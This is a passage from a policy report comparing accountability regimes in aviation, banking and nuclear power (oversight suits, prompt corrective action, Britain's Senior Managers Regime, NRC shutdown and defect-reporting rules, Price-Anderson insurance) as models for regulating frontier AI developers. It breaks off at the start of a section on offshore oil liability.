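Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had dealt with the FAA over training. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS.

Boeing removed Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that they had misled investors about the plane's safety. Neither admitted or denied the claim. Calhoun, a director since 2009, succeeded Muilenburg as chief executive and served until 2024.

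Forkner could have gone to prison, although he ranked far below the people who decided how Boeing would monitor safety. The law made it easier to charge an employee who had written incriminating messages to a colleague than a director who had never asked about safety.

### The duty of oversight as a safety tool

Because the duty protects the company, it may do little to protect passengers before an accident. Boeing's shares reached a record high on March 1, 2019, nine days before the second crash. A derivative suit that winter might have forced the board to examine MCAS, but shareholders had little reason to bring one and hardly any loss to claim. The court approved the settlement in February 2022, more than three years after the first crash.

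The FAA also acted late, but it could ground the plane. The U.S. grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, more than 80 times the derivative settlement. After the 2024 blowout, the FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month. Shareholders could not have obtained either measure by suing directors for breach of the duty of oversight.

Most oversight suits fail, by design. Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and *Marchand* and *In re Boeing* made it somewhat easier to win only where the board had almost no system for monitoring a central risk. A board that receives regular safety reports, discusses them and still makes a terrible decision is much less likely to be held liable, because judges look at how directors reached a decision and generally do not ask whether it was wise. Companies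 can also respond to these cases by adding a committee and writing careful minutes, without becoming any safer.

Still, the duty gives directors a reason to learn about their company's risks, whereas negligence and the Illinois liability shield can both give a company a reason not to investigate them. A board that arranges to hear nothing about a central risk breaches the duty in the first of Holland's two ways, so ignorance is a poor defence. Complying also costs little. If Boeing's directors had received regular safety reports from the start, someone might have asked why a single sensor could push the nose down. The reforms were clearly not sufficient, since the 2024 blowout came almost two years after the court approved them, but nobody knows how many other faults they helped Boeing catch.

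Delaware made such suits harder in March 2025. Shareholders have a right to inspect company records before they sue, and Boeing's shareholders had used that right to obtain more than 44,000 documents, including emails. Under the amended law, shareholders can usually get only formal records such as board minutes, materials directors received, and financial statements. To see anything more, they generally need a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that those specific documents are essential. Supporters of the change wanted to stop expensive searches through executives' inboxes, a reasonable aim given how many of these suits fail.

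The new limits would probably not have prevented the claim that Boeing's board had no safety system, since minutes without any regular discussion of safety are good evidence of that. The limits would have made the second claim harder to support, because emails helped show what the directors learned after the Lion Air crash and how they reacted. If a director now ignores an emailed warning, the records that shareholders can ordinarily inspect may not show it.

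## Banks: capital thresholds with automatic consequences and named responsible managers

Boeing's directors faced a lawsuit only after two crashes had cost the company billions of dollars. American banking law requires regulators to intervene earlier. If a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, they must restrict the bank and eventually close it, even if nobody has broken a rule. Britain makes senior bankers personally responsible for named parts of the business. The AI laws in California and the European Union include neither automatic intervention nor personal responsibility for named managers.

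### How prompt corrective action works

A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safe as long as some capital is left. If a bank fails with too little to repay them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor for each type of account, from a fund that banks pay into.

In the 1980s regulators often let failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", now section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title. The law puts every insured bank into one of five categories. The ratios below come from the June 2026 version of the eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the online text of the rules for nationally chartered banks.

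| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
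| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Not used | Not used | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets |

The leverage ratio divides a bank's core capital by its total assets. The other three ratios divide capital, defined with varying strictness, by assets weighted for risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. A bank that falls short on any one ratio drops to the lower category. The largest banks must also pass an additional leverage test.

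Millbrook, an invented bank, has $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital. Its leverage ratio is 6%, so it is well capitalized. For simplicity, this example assumes its loans are safe enough that only the leverage ratio matters.

Property prices fall, and Millbrook writes off $150 million in loans. Capital and assets both shrink by that amount, and the ratio is now

$450 million ÷ $9.85 billion ≈ 4.6%

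which makes Millbrook adequately capitalized. Not much changes, although it now needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers.

After another $100 million in losses, the ratio is 3.6% and Millbrook is undercapitalized. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and it can't pay dividends. Until the regulator accepts the plan, Millbrook may not grow, and it generally may not open branches or start new lines of business. Any company that controls Millbrook must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. This is an exception to the usual rule that a parent company isn't liable for its subsidiary's obligations.

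A further $100 million in losses brings the ratio to 2.6%, which makes Millbrook significantly undercapitalized. The regulator must choose at least one stronger measure. It can make the bank sell shares or merge, limit the interest it pays, end its riskiest activities, or order a new election of directors. It can also make the bank dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized. Those who want their jobs back must prove that their return would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover. Senior executives get no bonuses or raises without the regulator's written approval.

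Another $75 million in losses lowers Millbrook's ratio to 1.8%, which makes it critically undercapitalized. Within 90 days, the regulator must put the bank under the control of a receiver, who usually sells or winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it for a time. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why that course would be better. It must renew that decision every 90 days. If Millbrook is still critically undercapitalized about a year after reaching this category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

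Nobody has to prove misconduct at any of these stages. Millbrook also cannot decide for itself when it has done enough, unlike OpenAI, which wrote its own standard for resuming work on Astra. The regulator may accept the bank's plan only if the plan rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to succeed.

### Why the thresholds came too late after 2008

On paper, Millbrook closes with $175 million in capital to spare, and the insurance fund should lose nothing. Real banks did far worse after the 2008 financial crisis, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories:

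| What had happened by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. For a bank of Millbrook's size, that would be about $2.7 billion, more than six times all the losses it had admitted before it closed. These banks' loans must have been worth far less than their books showed. A bank usually records a loss only after a borrower is clearly in trouble, and managers who want to keep their bank open have a strong incentive to delay recording it.

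Another 25 banks failed without first entering the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO took account of the banks' financial condition, those that had gone through prompt corrective action lost one to three percentage points less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the system than it looks. One of the two groups has only 25 banks, which tended to be larger and to run out of cash rather than capital. A study of failed banks also leaves out any bank that stayed healthy because of the rules. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, which could be the system's main benefit. But the data do show that by the time a bank had crossed a threshold, it was usually too late to save it cheaply.

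Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble long before it failed. GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5% of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically 631 days ahead. Bad loans, a shortage of assets the bank could sell quickly, and heavy lending to one sector were all warning signs a year or two before failure.

The law lets a regulator treat a bank as one capital category lower because of unsafe practices, but the regulator cannot use this power to treat it as critically undercapitalized. Regulators also had other enforcement powers but used them inconsistently. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% faced no enforcement action outside the capital rules until their last 90 days. That share later fell to about 8%.

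GAO recommended that regulators consider higher capital thresholds, thresholds that vary with a bank's risks, and additional triggers that would force regulators to act early on unsafe practices. Of 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system and only one wanted to scrap it without a replacement. GAO acknowledged that a more sensitive trigger would also catch healthy banks, which might then take expensive and unnecessary measures.

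A separate review by the regulators' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that relying on capital limited what the rules could achieve. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for new triggers.

### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. According to the company's annual report, these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their book value at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the bank's entire capital at $15.5 billion.

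Counting the loss in full would have wiped out nearly all of that capital. Yet the parent company reported a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

On March 8, 2023, the parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion had accumulated by March 10, when California closed the bank. About 94% of deposits had been uninsured at the end of 2022, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly. The run lasted two days, so a 45-day deadline for a capital plan would have been no help.

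First Republic Bank failed on May 1 after the panic spread. It had been well capitalized at every examination, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023). Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $15.6 billion, and the estimate for Silicon Valley Bank was $16.1 billion by then.

As in 2008, supervisors had seen problems and acted slowly. The Federal Reserve had been warning Silicon Valley Bank about its risk management since 2018. It started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. Signature Bank failed the same month. The FDIC had recommended in 2018 that Signature plan better for a cash shortage, and it took enforcement action the day before the bank closed.

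Republic First Bank of Philadelphia, a smaller bank, reached the lowest capital category before it closed in April 2024, but the threshold took effect too late to prevent a large loss. The bank had also left losses on its bonds out of its capital. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024), it then decided it could no longer hold the bonds to maturity and would probably have to sell them. It had to recognize the losses, which made it critically undercapitalized, and Pennsylvania closed it. The deposit insurance fund lost an estimated $667 million, about 11% of the bank's assets at the end of 2023.

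After the 2023 failures, GAO asked Congress to require triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. FDIC officials agreed that these could help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023 and would cost little to introduce. But they warned that the next crisis might have different causes, and that the public could see some triggers as limits on lending. Federal Reserve officials defended their examiners' discretion over when to escalate a concern, arguing that fixed criteria might not suit new risks. Their argument is less convincing because examiners did not use that discretion in time before the 2023 failures.

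Congress had not acted by February 2026, GAO reports, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns.

A similar problem could arise if an AI law tied its consequences to a single test score. Regulators could easily prove that a model had exceeded the score, but a model could stay below it while becoming dangerous in ways the test did not measure. Using several triggers would catch more of these cases but also cause more false alarms. Regulators would also need the power to act quickly even if no trigger had been met, and probably some duty to use it.

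Banking law also makes the government examine its own part in a failure. If a failed bank costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate why and review how the regulator supervised the bank, generally within six months.

### Named managers in Britain

Prompt corrective action lets American regulators remove a bank's leaders without deciding who caused the trouble. Britain's approach focuses on individual responsibility. After the 2008 crisis, senior British bankers could often avoid blame because decisions had passed through committees and no one was clearly responsible for them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016.

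Anyone who takes a senior management role at a bank needs a regulator's approval and a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. Some duties must always be assigned to someone, and the Bank of England gives the example of responsibility for following the rules on outsourcing. Two regulators enforce the regime: the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which deals with how firms treat customers and markets.

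A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

Separate conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules.

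This standard is much closer to negligence than to Delaware's duty of oversight, under which shareholders must prove bad faith. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, were subject to a similar regime. When it sold its model Wren without working monitoring in May, the regulator could look up which executive's statement covered monitoring. It could then fine that executive before anyone got hurt, even if they had sincerely believed the monitoring would be ready.

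### Why the government dropped the reversed burden of proof

Under the original, tougher law, passed in 2013, a manager would have been guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a rule in their area, unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop this reversed burden of proof.

It mainly argued that a reversed burden would be disproportionate for many of the small firms that would be covered under its new plan to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry. Managers might also have challenged the rule under human rights law. Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, said it made little difference to the substance of the regime.

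Bailey was probably right about well-documented cases, since regulators can demand a bank's records and question its staff. The burden of proof matters more when poor records leave it unclear what an executive did about a known risk. The executive then loses under the 2013 version, while the regulator loses under the current one. The 2013 version would have given managers a stronger reason to keep good records, but it could also have punished someone who acted sensibly but wrote little down.

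### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, it planned to move TSB to a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. TSB made the switch over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems, some of which lasted for months.

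The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the move to a new platform, and he was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the switch, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to happen rather than what they had done. The suppliers had also qualified their own assurances.

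Abarca told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter, but he had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically. He also did not have TSB formally reassess SABIS after earlier, smaller parts of the move went wrong. The regulator concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly. It did not accuse him of dishonesty and acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017.

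An AI executive could easily make a similar mistake by approving a release on the assurance that the safeguards will be ready, without asking which tests are complete.

Abarca's fine was £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but British rules bar firms from paying such a fine for an employee or insuring against it, so he lost more of his own money than Boeing's directors did in their $237.5 million settlement.

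### How often regulators have used the regime

O'Connor, who analysed the TSB case, called the action against Abarca a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual. His fine seems to have been only the second on a senior bank manager in the regime's first seven years. In 2018 the regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a further fine of about £1.1 million over a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Abarca's case is the better test of whether regulators can hold an executive responsible for a failure in the part of the business they run, because Staley's cases concerned his own conduct.

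Cases are also slow. The regulator fined Abarca almost five years after the switch, although it knew from his statement of responsibilities whom to investigate. It still had to establish what he knew at each stage and what a reasonable person would have done, and such a statement does little to speed up that work.

The regime could be working despite the small number of fines, since managers who fear a fine may be more careful. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, though banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Macquarie University researchers who interviewed people working under Australia's similar regime also heard that executives had become more diligent. Both findings are based on what insiders reported rather than on a measured change in risk.

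There is little independent evidence on outcomes, and more would be hard to get. Britain tightened its rules on bankers' pay and banks' capital in the same period, so a fall in misconduct or risk-taking could have several causes. The most believable benefit is modest. An executive who must sign a statement about a risk will probably ask more questions about it, and colleagues will know whom to tell when something goes wrong.

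### Cost, delay and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms complain most about paperwork and slow approvals. Regulators have up to three months to decide on a new senior manager, and backlogs after the pandemic made some firms wait longer. A bank that needs a new head of risk may have to leave the job unfilled or use a temporary replacement. Firms also have to certify each year that many less senior employees are fit for their jobs, which takes a lot of work, though regulators will probably never investigate these employees.

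In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. The Treasury wanted to reduce the number of roles that need advance approval, cut the deadline for approval decisions to two months, and take the yearly certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could design lighter ones. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to apply for approval when a manager leaves unexpectedly, and letting them report changes to statements of responsibilities less often. The regulators planned to make the first changes in 2026, while the Treasury's larger ones needed legislation.

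If firms report less often, a regulator could have an outdated statement when something goes wrong, although the firm would still have to keep its own copy current. The proposals would otherwise keep the core of the regime. Senior managers would still have individual statements and have to take reasonable steps.

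## Nuclear plants: mandatory shutdown, reporting by directors and pooled insurance

The safety limits in an American nuclear reactor's licence apply to physical quantities such as pressure and temperature. This makes them harder to evade than a capital threshold, which a bank can stay above for a long time by overvaluing its loans. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down and get permission to restart it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Directors in the nuclear industry also have a personal duty to report serious defects, and the owners of all large reactors must help pay for a major accident at any one of them.

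### What happens when a reactor exceeds a safety limit

A company that wants to run a reactor must propose "technical specifications", the detailed conditions under which the reactor will operate. The NRC can add to these before they become an appendix to the licence (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*).

The specifications come from a safety analysis of how the plant would behave in various accidents. In an example from the NRC, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the plant's licence would set that as the limit.

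The federal rule on the subject, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, reserves the term "safety limit" for variables that protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must take four steps:

1. Shut the reactor down.
2. Notify the NRC.
3. Review what happened, and record the cause and the reasons for the chosen remedy.
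4. Keep the reactor off until the NRC authorises a restart.

Automatic devices should make this sequence rare, because the operator has to set them to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. A reactor with a pressure limit of 1,325 normally runs at about 1,000 and shuts itself down somewhere in between.

The licence is more lenient about lesser problems. "Limiting conditions for operation" describe the minimum equipment a plant needs to run safely. If one of two emergency generators fails, for example, the operator can often keep the reactor running for up to 72 hours while repairing it. The operator must shut the reactor down only if it misses that deadline, and one set of NRC specifications requires a cold shutdown within the next 36 hours. The operator generally doesn't need permission to restart after the repair. This leniency is sensible because stopping a reactor for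 every broken pump would be expensive and an abrupt shutdown carries some risk.

OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model resembles a reactor's safety limit, except that OpenAI writes the standard for resuming work, which let it continue some work on Astra in August. A reactor operator cannot set its own standard for restarting. The lesser conditions in a reactor's licence may be a more useful template for AI safeguards. Under a similar licence, Larkfield, the invented AI company, could have had 72 hours to repair its broken monitoring before it had to take its model Wren offline, and nobody would have had to establish exactly how dangerous Wren was.

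### The duty of directors to report defects

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 makes individuals responsible for reporting danger to the regulator. The NRC's rules under it, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, are usually called Part 21. They apply to companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities or supply safety-related parts for them.

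A director or "responsible officer", meaning a president, vice-president or other executive in charge of the regulated work, must notify the NRC on receiving information that reasonably indicates either of two things:

- The facility or part has a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.
- It breaks a rule or licence condition that relates to such a hazard.

Directors are excused from reporting a defect only if they actually know that the NRC has already been told. A defect includes any condition in a safety-related part that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit, so the duty to report can begin well before the reactor exceeds one.

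Part 21 also requires the company to have procedures for informing its directors, because a duty that depends on what they know would otherwise be easy to avoid. The company has 60 days from discovering a possible defect to evaluate it, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. After the evaluation, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. A director can ask someone else to make the report but remains responsible for it.

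In the slowest permitted case without an interim report, the NRC hears about a defect after

60 days + 5 working days + 2 days ≈ 69 days

which is a long time for a serious hazard. The 60 days also start only when the company completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a company that is slow to write things down gains time.

A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC of a defect faces a civil penalty. The maximum in 2025 was about $372,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Failing to report for a month could in principle cost one person about $11 million, although the NRC would be unlikely to seek that much. The NRC can also penalise a licensed company without showing that anyone knew about the defect, and wilful violations are crimes.

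Unlike shareholders who sue under Delaware's duty of oversight, the NRC can act against a director for failing to report even if the company has not yet lost any money. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require the company to report, but not its directors.

When a company that runs a power plant files the event reports its licence requires, those reports also satisfy its directors' personal duty to report under Section 206. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it means the personal duty matters most at suppliers and at operators whose reports are missing or inadequate.

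In September 2026 the NRC proposed to "clarify and update" its rules on reporting defects as part of a broad overhaul, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). According to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations are under revision, and the NRC may not have adequately studied their combined effect on safety.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

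In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, when they found a hole beside it about the size of a football. Coolant had leaked through the crack for years, and its boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. The NRC later estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance that the damage would have led to core damage in the year before the shutdown.

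The reactor had not exceeded a safety limit, because the pressure in the vessel stayed normal. A lesser licence condition did forbid any leak through the vessel itself. But the licence allowed leaks of up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and the instruments couldn't show where such a small leak came from. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio had the same weakness, because it was at an acceptable level but didn't measure the relevant problem.

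FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the reactor's lid. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their inspections. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but the company preferred to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. It assured the NRC in letters and meetings that its earlier inspections gave good reason to rule out leaking nozzles. In fact, hardened acid deposits had covered part of the lid during those inspections and hidden many of the nozzles.

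NRC staff had already drafted an order to shut the plant down, but they accepted a shutdown on February 16, 2002, six weeks after their original deadline. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff had made this decision largely to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

| Who | Consequences |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company | $5.45 million civil penalty proposed by the NRC in 2005; $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement in 2006 |
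| David Geisen, engineering manager | Convicted in 2007 over false statements to the NRC; three years' probation, including four months of home confinement, and a $7,500 fine |
| Andrew Siemaszko, engineer | Convicted in 2008 over false statements to the NRC; three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |
| Rodney Cook, contractor | Acquitted in 2007 |

Prosecutors relied on the general law against lying to the federal government, not on Section 206. They charged the people who had prepared the statements to the regulator, as happened at Boeing, but no director. To use Section 206 against a director, the NRC would have had to show that the director had received information about the danger and knowingly failed to pass it on.

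Geisen's case shows that liability can depend on how the law defines knowledge. The judge allowed the jury to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC also tried to ban him from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board overturned the ban in 2009 because the staff had not proved that he actually knew his statements were false. A law that penalises only "knowing and conscious" silence could fail in the same way against an AI executive who chose not to read a test report.

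The shutdown cost the company far more than the penalties did. Davis-Besse stayed closed until the NRC allowed it to restart in March 2004, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million, some 18 times the two payments combined. The company bore these costs even though no member of the public had been injured or had to prove anything.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays victims

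If the lining had burst and radiation had escaped, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 would have governed compensation. The Act makes the reactor's owner responsible for all nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call "channelling" liability, victims don't have to work out which contractor was at fault, and suppliers don't each need their own nuclear insurance.

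After a severe release, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to link their injuries to the accident. About 2,000 people who blamed their illnesses on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost in court, largely because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause them.

The money comes from two layers of insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owner must first buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million for each plant site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one that no longer operates. The fund for one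 accident is therefore

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, and the act does not specify where that money would come from.

The owners would pay their share in installments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full pool would take nearly seven years. This limit protects the owners' finances but could leave some victims waiting.

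No American accident has come close to using the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident. They responded quickly at first. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the litigation did not end until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

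Three reactors at Fukushima released radiation in 2011, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American liability for a similar accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, including a separate pool payment for each reactor. Victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of their compensation.

### Whether the cap makes owners careless

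Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely because they depend on the probability of accidents that have almost never happened. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor, and a later correction reduced this to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in 2008 was $600,000.

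Under pooled insurance, liability to the public gives an owner hardly any reason to run its plant more safely than other owners run theirs. Suppose a reactor causes $100 billion in damage. Its owner's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owner then owes the pool $165.9 million, which is less than 0.2% of the damage. The owner of a blameless reactor elsewhere in the country owes the same amount.

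Owners have stronger reasons to be careful, however. A serious accident destroys a plant worth billions of dollars. Even the hole at Davis-Besse, which harmed nobody outside the plant, cost its owner more than three times what the company would have owed the pool after a catastrophe. The cap does remove an incentive, as critics say, but the regulator's power to close a plant replaces much of it.

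Under Price-Anderson, the government promises to cover the entire liability of contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, so they have even less reason than other companies to fear victims' claims. The act therefore allows penalties for safety violations, and the contractors' directors and employees can face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules. Stronger penalties for individuals make sense when the company itself will not pay for the harm.

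Defenders of pooling reply that owners who share losses have a reason to watch one another. The nuclear industry does this unusually well. After Three Mile Island, it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and gives the owner a confidential grade. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the results. When the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives soon left.

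The insurance pool probably doesn't explain much of this. When the industry founded the institute in 1979, an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at another plant. Owners were more afraid that a second accident would turn the public and Congress against nuclear power. Peer inspection has limits, since neither the institute nor the NRC's inspectors found the hole at Davis-Besse before the repair crew did.

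### What writers on AI want to copy

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they examine, because both could cause more harm than any company could pay for. They want to strengthen the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide, by requiring companies to document how they deal with emerging risks and why they accepted trade-offs between safety and other goals. The proposal responds partly to research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

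Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify companies that follow these practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

The liability cap gave Congress a strong bargaining position in 1957 because utilities and their suppliers were unwilling to build reactors without one. AI developers have already spent enormous sums without one. OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield suggests that developers would still value a cap, so a legislature could ask for something in return. But a legislature would have more to offer if developers first faced clear liability, as they would under the ARCH Act. The nuclear bargain was also not really voluntary, since nobody can legally run a commercial reactor without a licence.

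Kierans and colleagues also want to copy the rule that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their models. Price-Anderson goes further in one respect, because its insurance covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. The comparison is strongest for stolen models. It is weaker when a customer misuses a model that the developer chose to sell, because nuclear operators do not offer the public access to their reactors.

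The nuclear analogy is weakest for the strictest rules, such as mandatory shutdown. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel will withstand, and two people who read the same gauge will normally agree. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable limit for an AI model. Even Astra's crossing was debatable, and if the law had required a shutdown at OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company and a regulator could have spent months in court over whether the model had reached it.

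The United States also has no agency that licenses AI models. The NRC has more than 2,000 staff, stations inspectors permanently at the plants, and recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Even with these resources, it accepted misleading answers about Davis-Besse. An agency as small as the EU's model-evaluation unit would depend even more on what developers told it.

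Pooling would also be difficult because only a few companies train frontier models. Nuclear owners share losses across 95 reactors, and each reactor's share is small enough for its owner to survive. A pool of AI developers would spread the cost much less. Five developers could probably match the nuclear fund, at about $3 billion each, but that would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Size is also a better guide to danger in nuclear power than in AI. Price-Anderson leaves reactors below 100 megawatts out of the pool, which is reasonable because a small reactor usually contains less radioactive material, but a small AI company could release a model as dangerous as a large competitor's.

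Section 206 would be much easier to adapt, because it needs neither a licence nor an agreed measure of capability. Under a similar rule, Larkfield's chief executive would have had to tell a regulator in May that Wren was on sale without working monitoring. The regulator would still need the power to act on the report.

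## Offshore oil: a liability cap that falls when a safety rule is broken

The cap on nuclear liability applies however careless a reactor's owner was, but an offshore oil company loses its cap if it caused a spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety rule. Congress created this arrangement in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The law's biggest test came in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico.

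### How a company loses the cap

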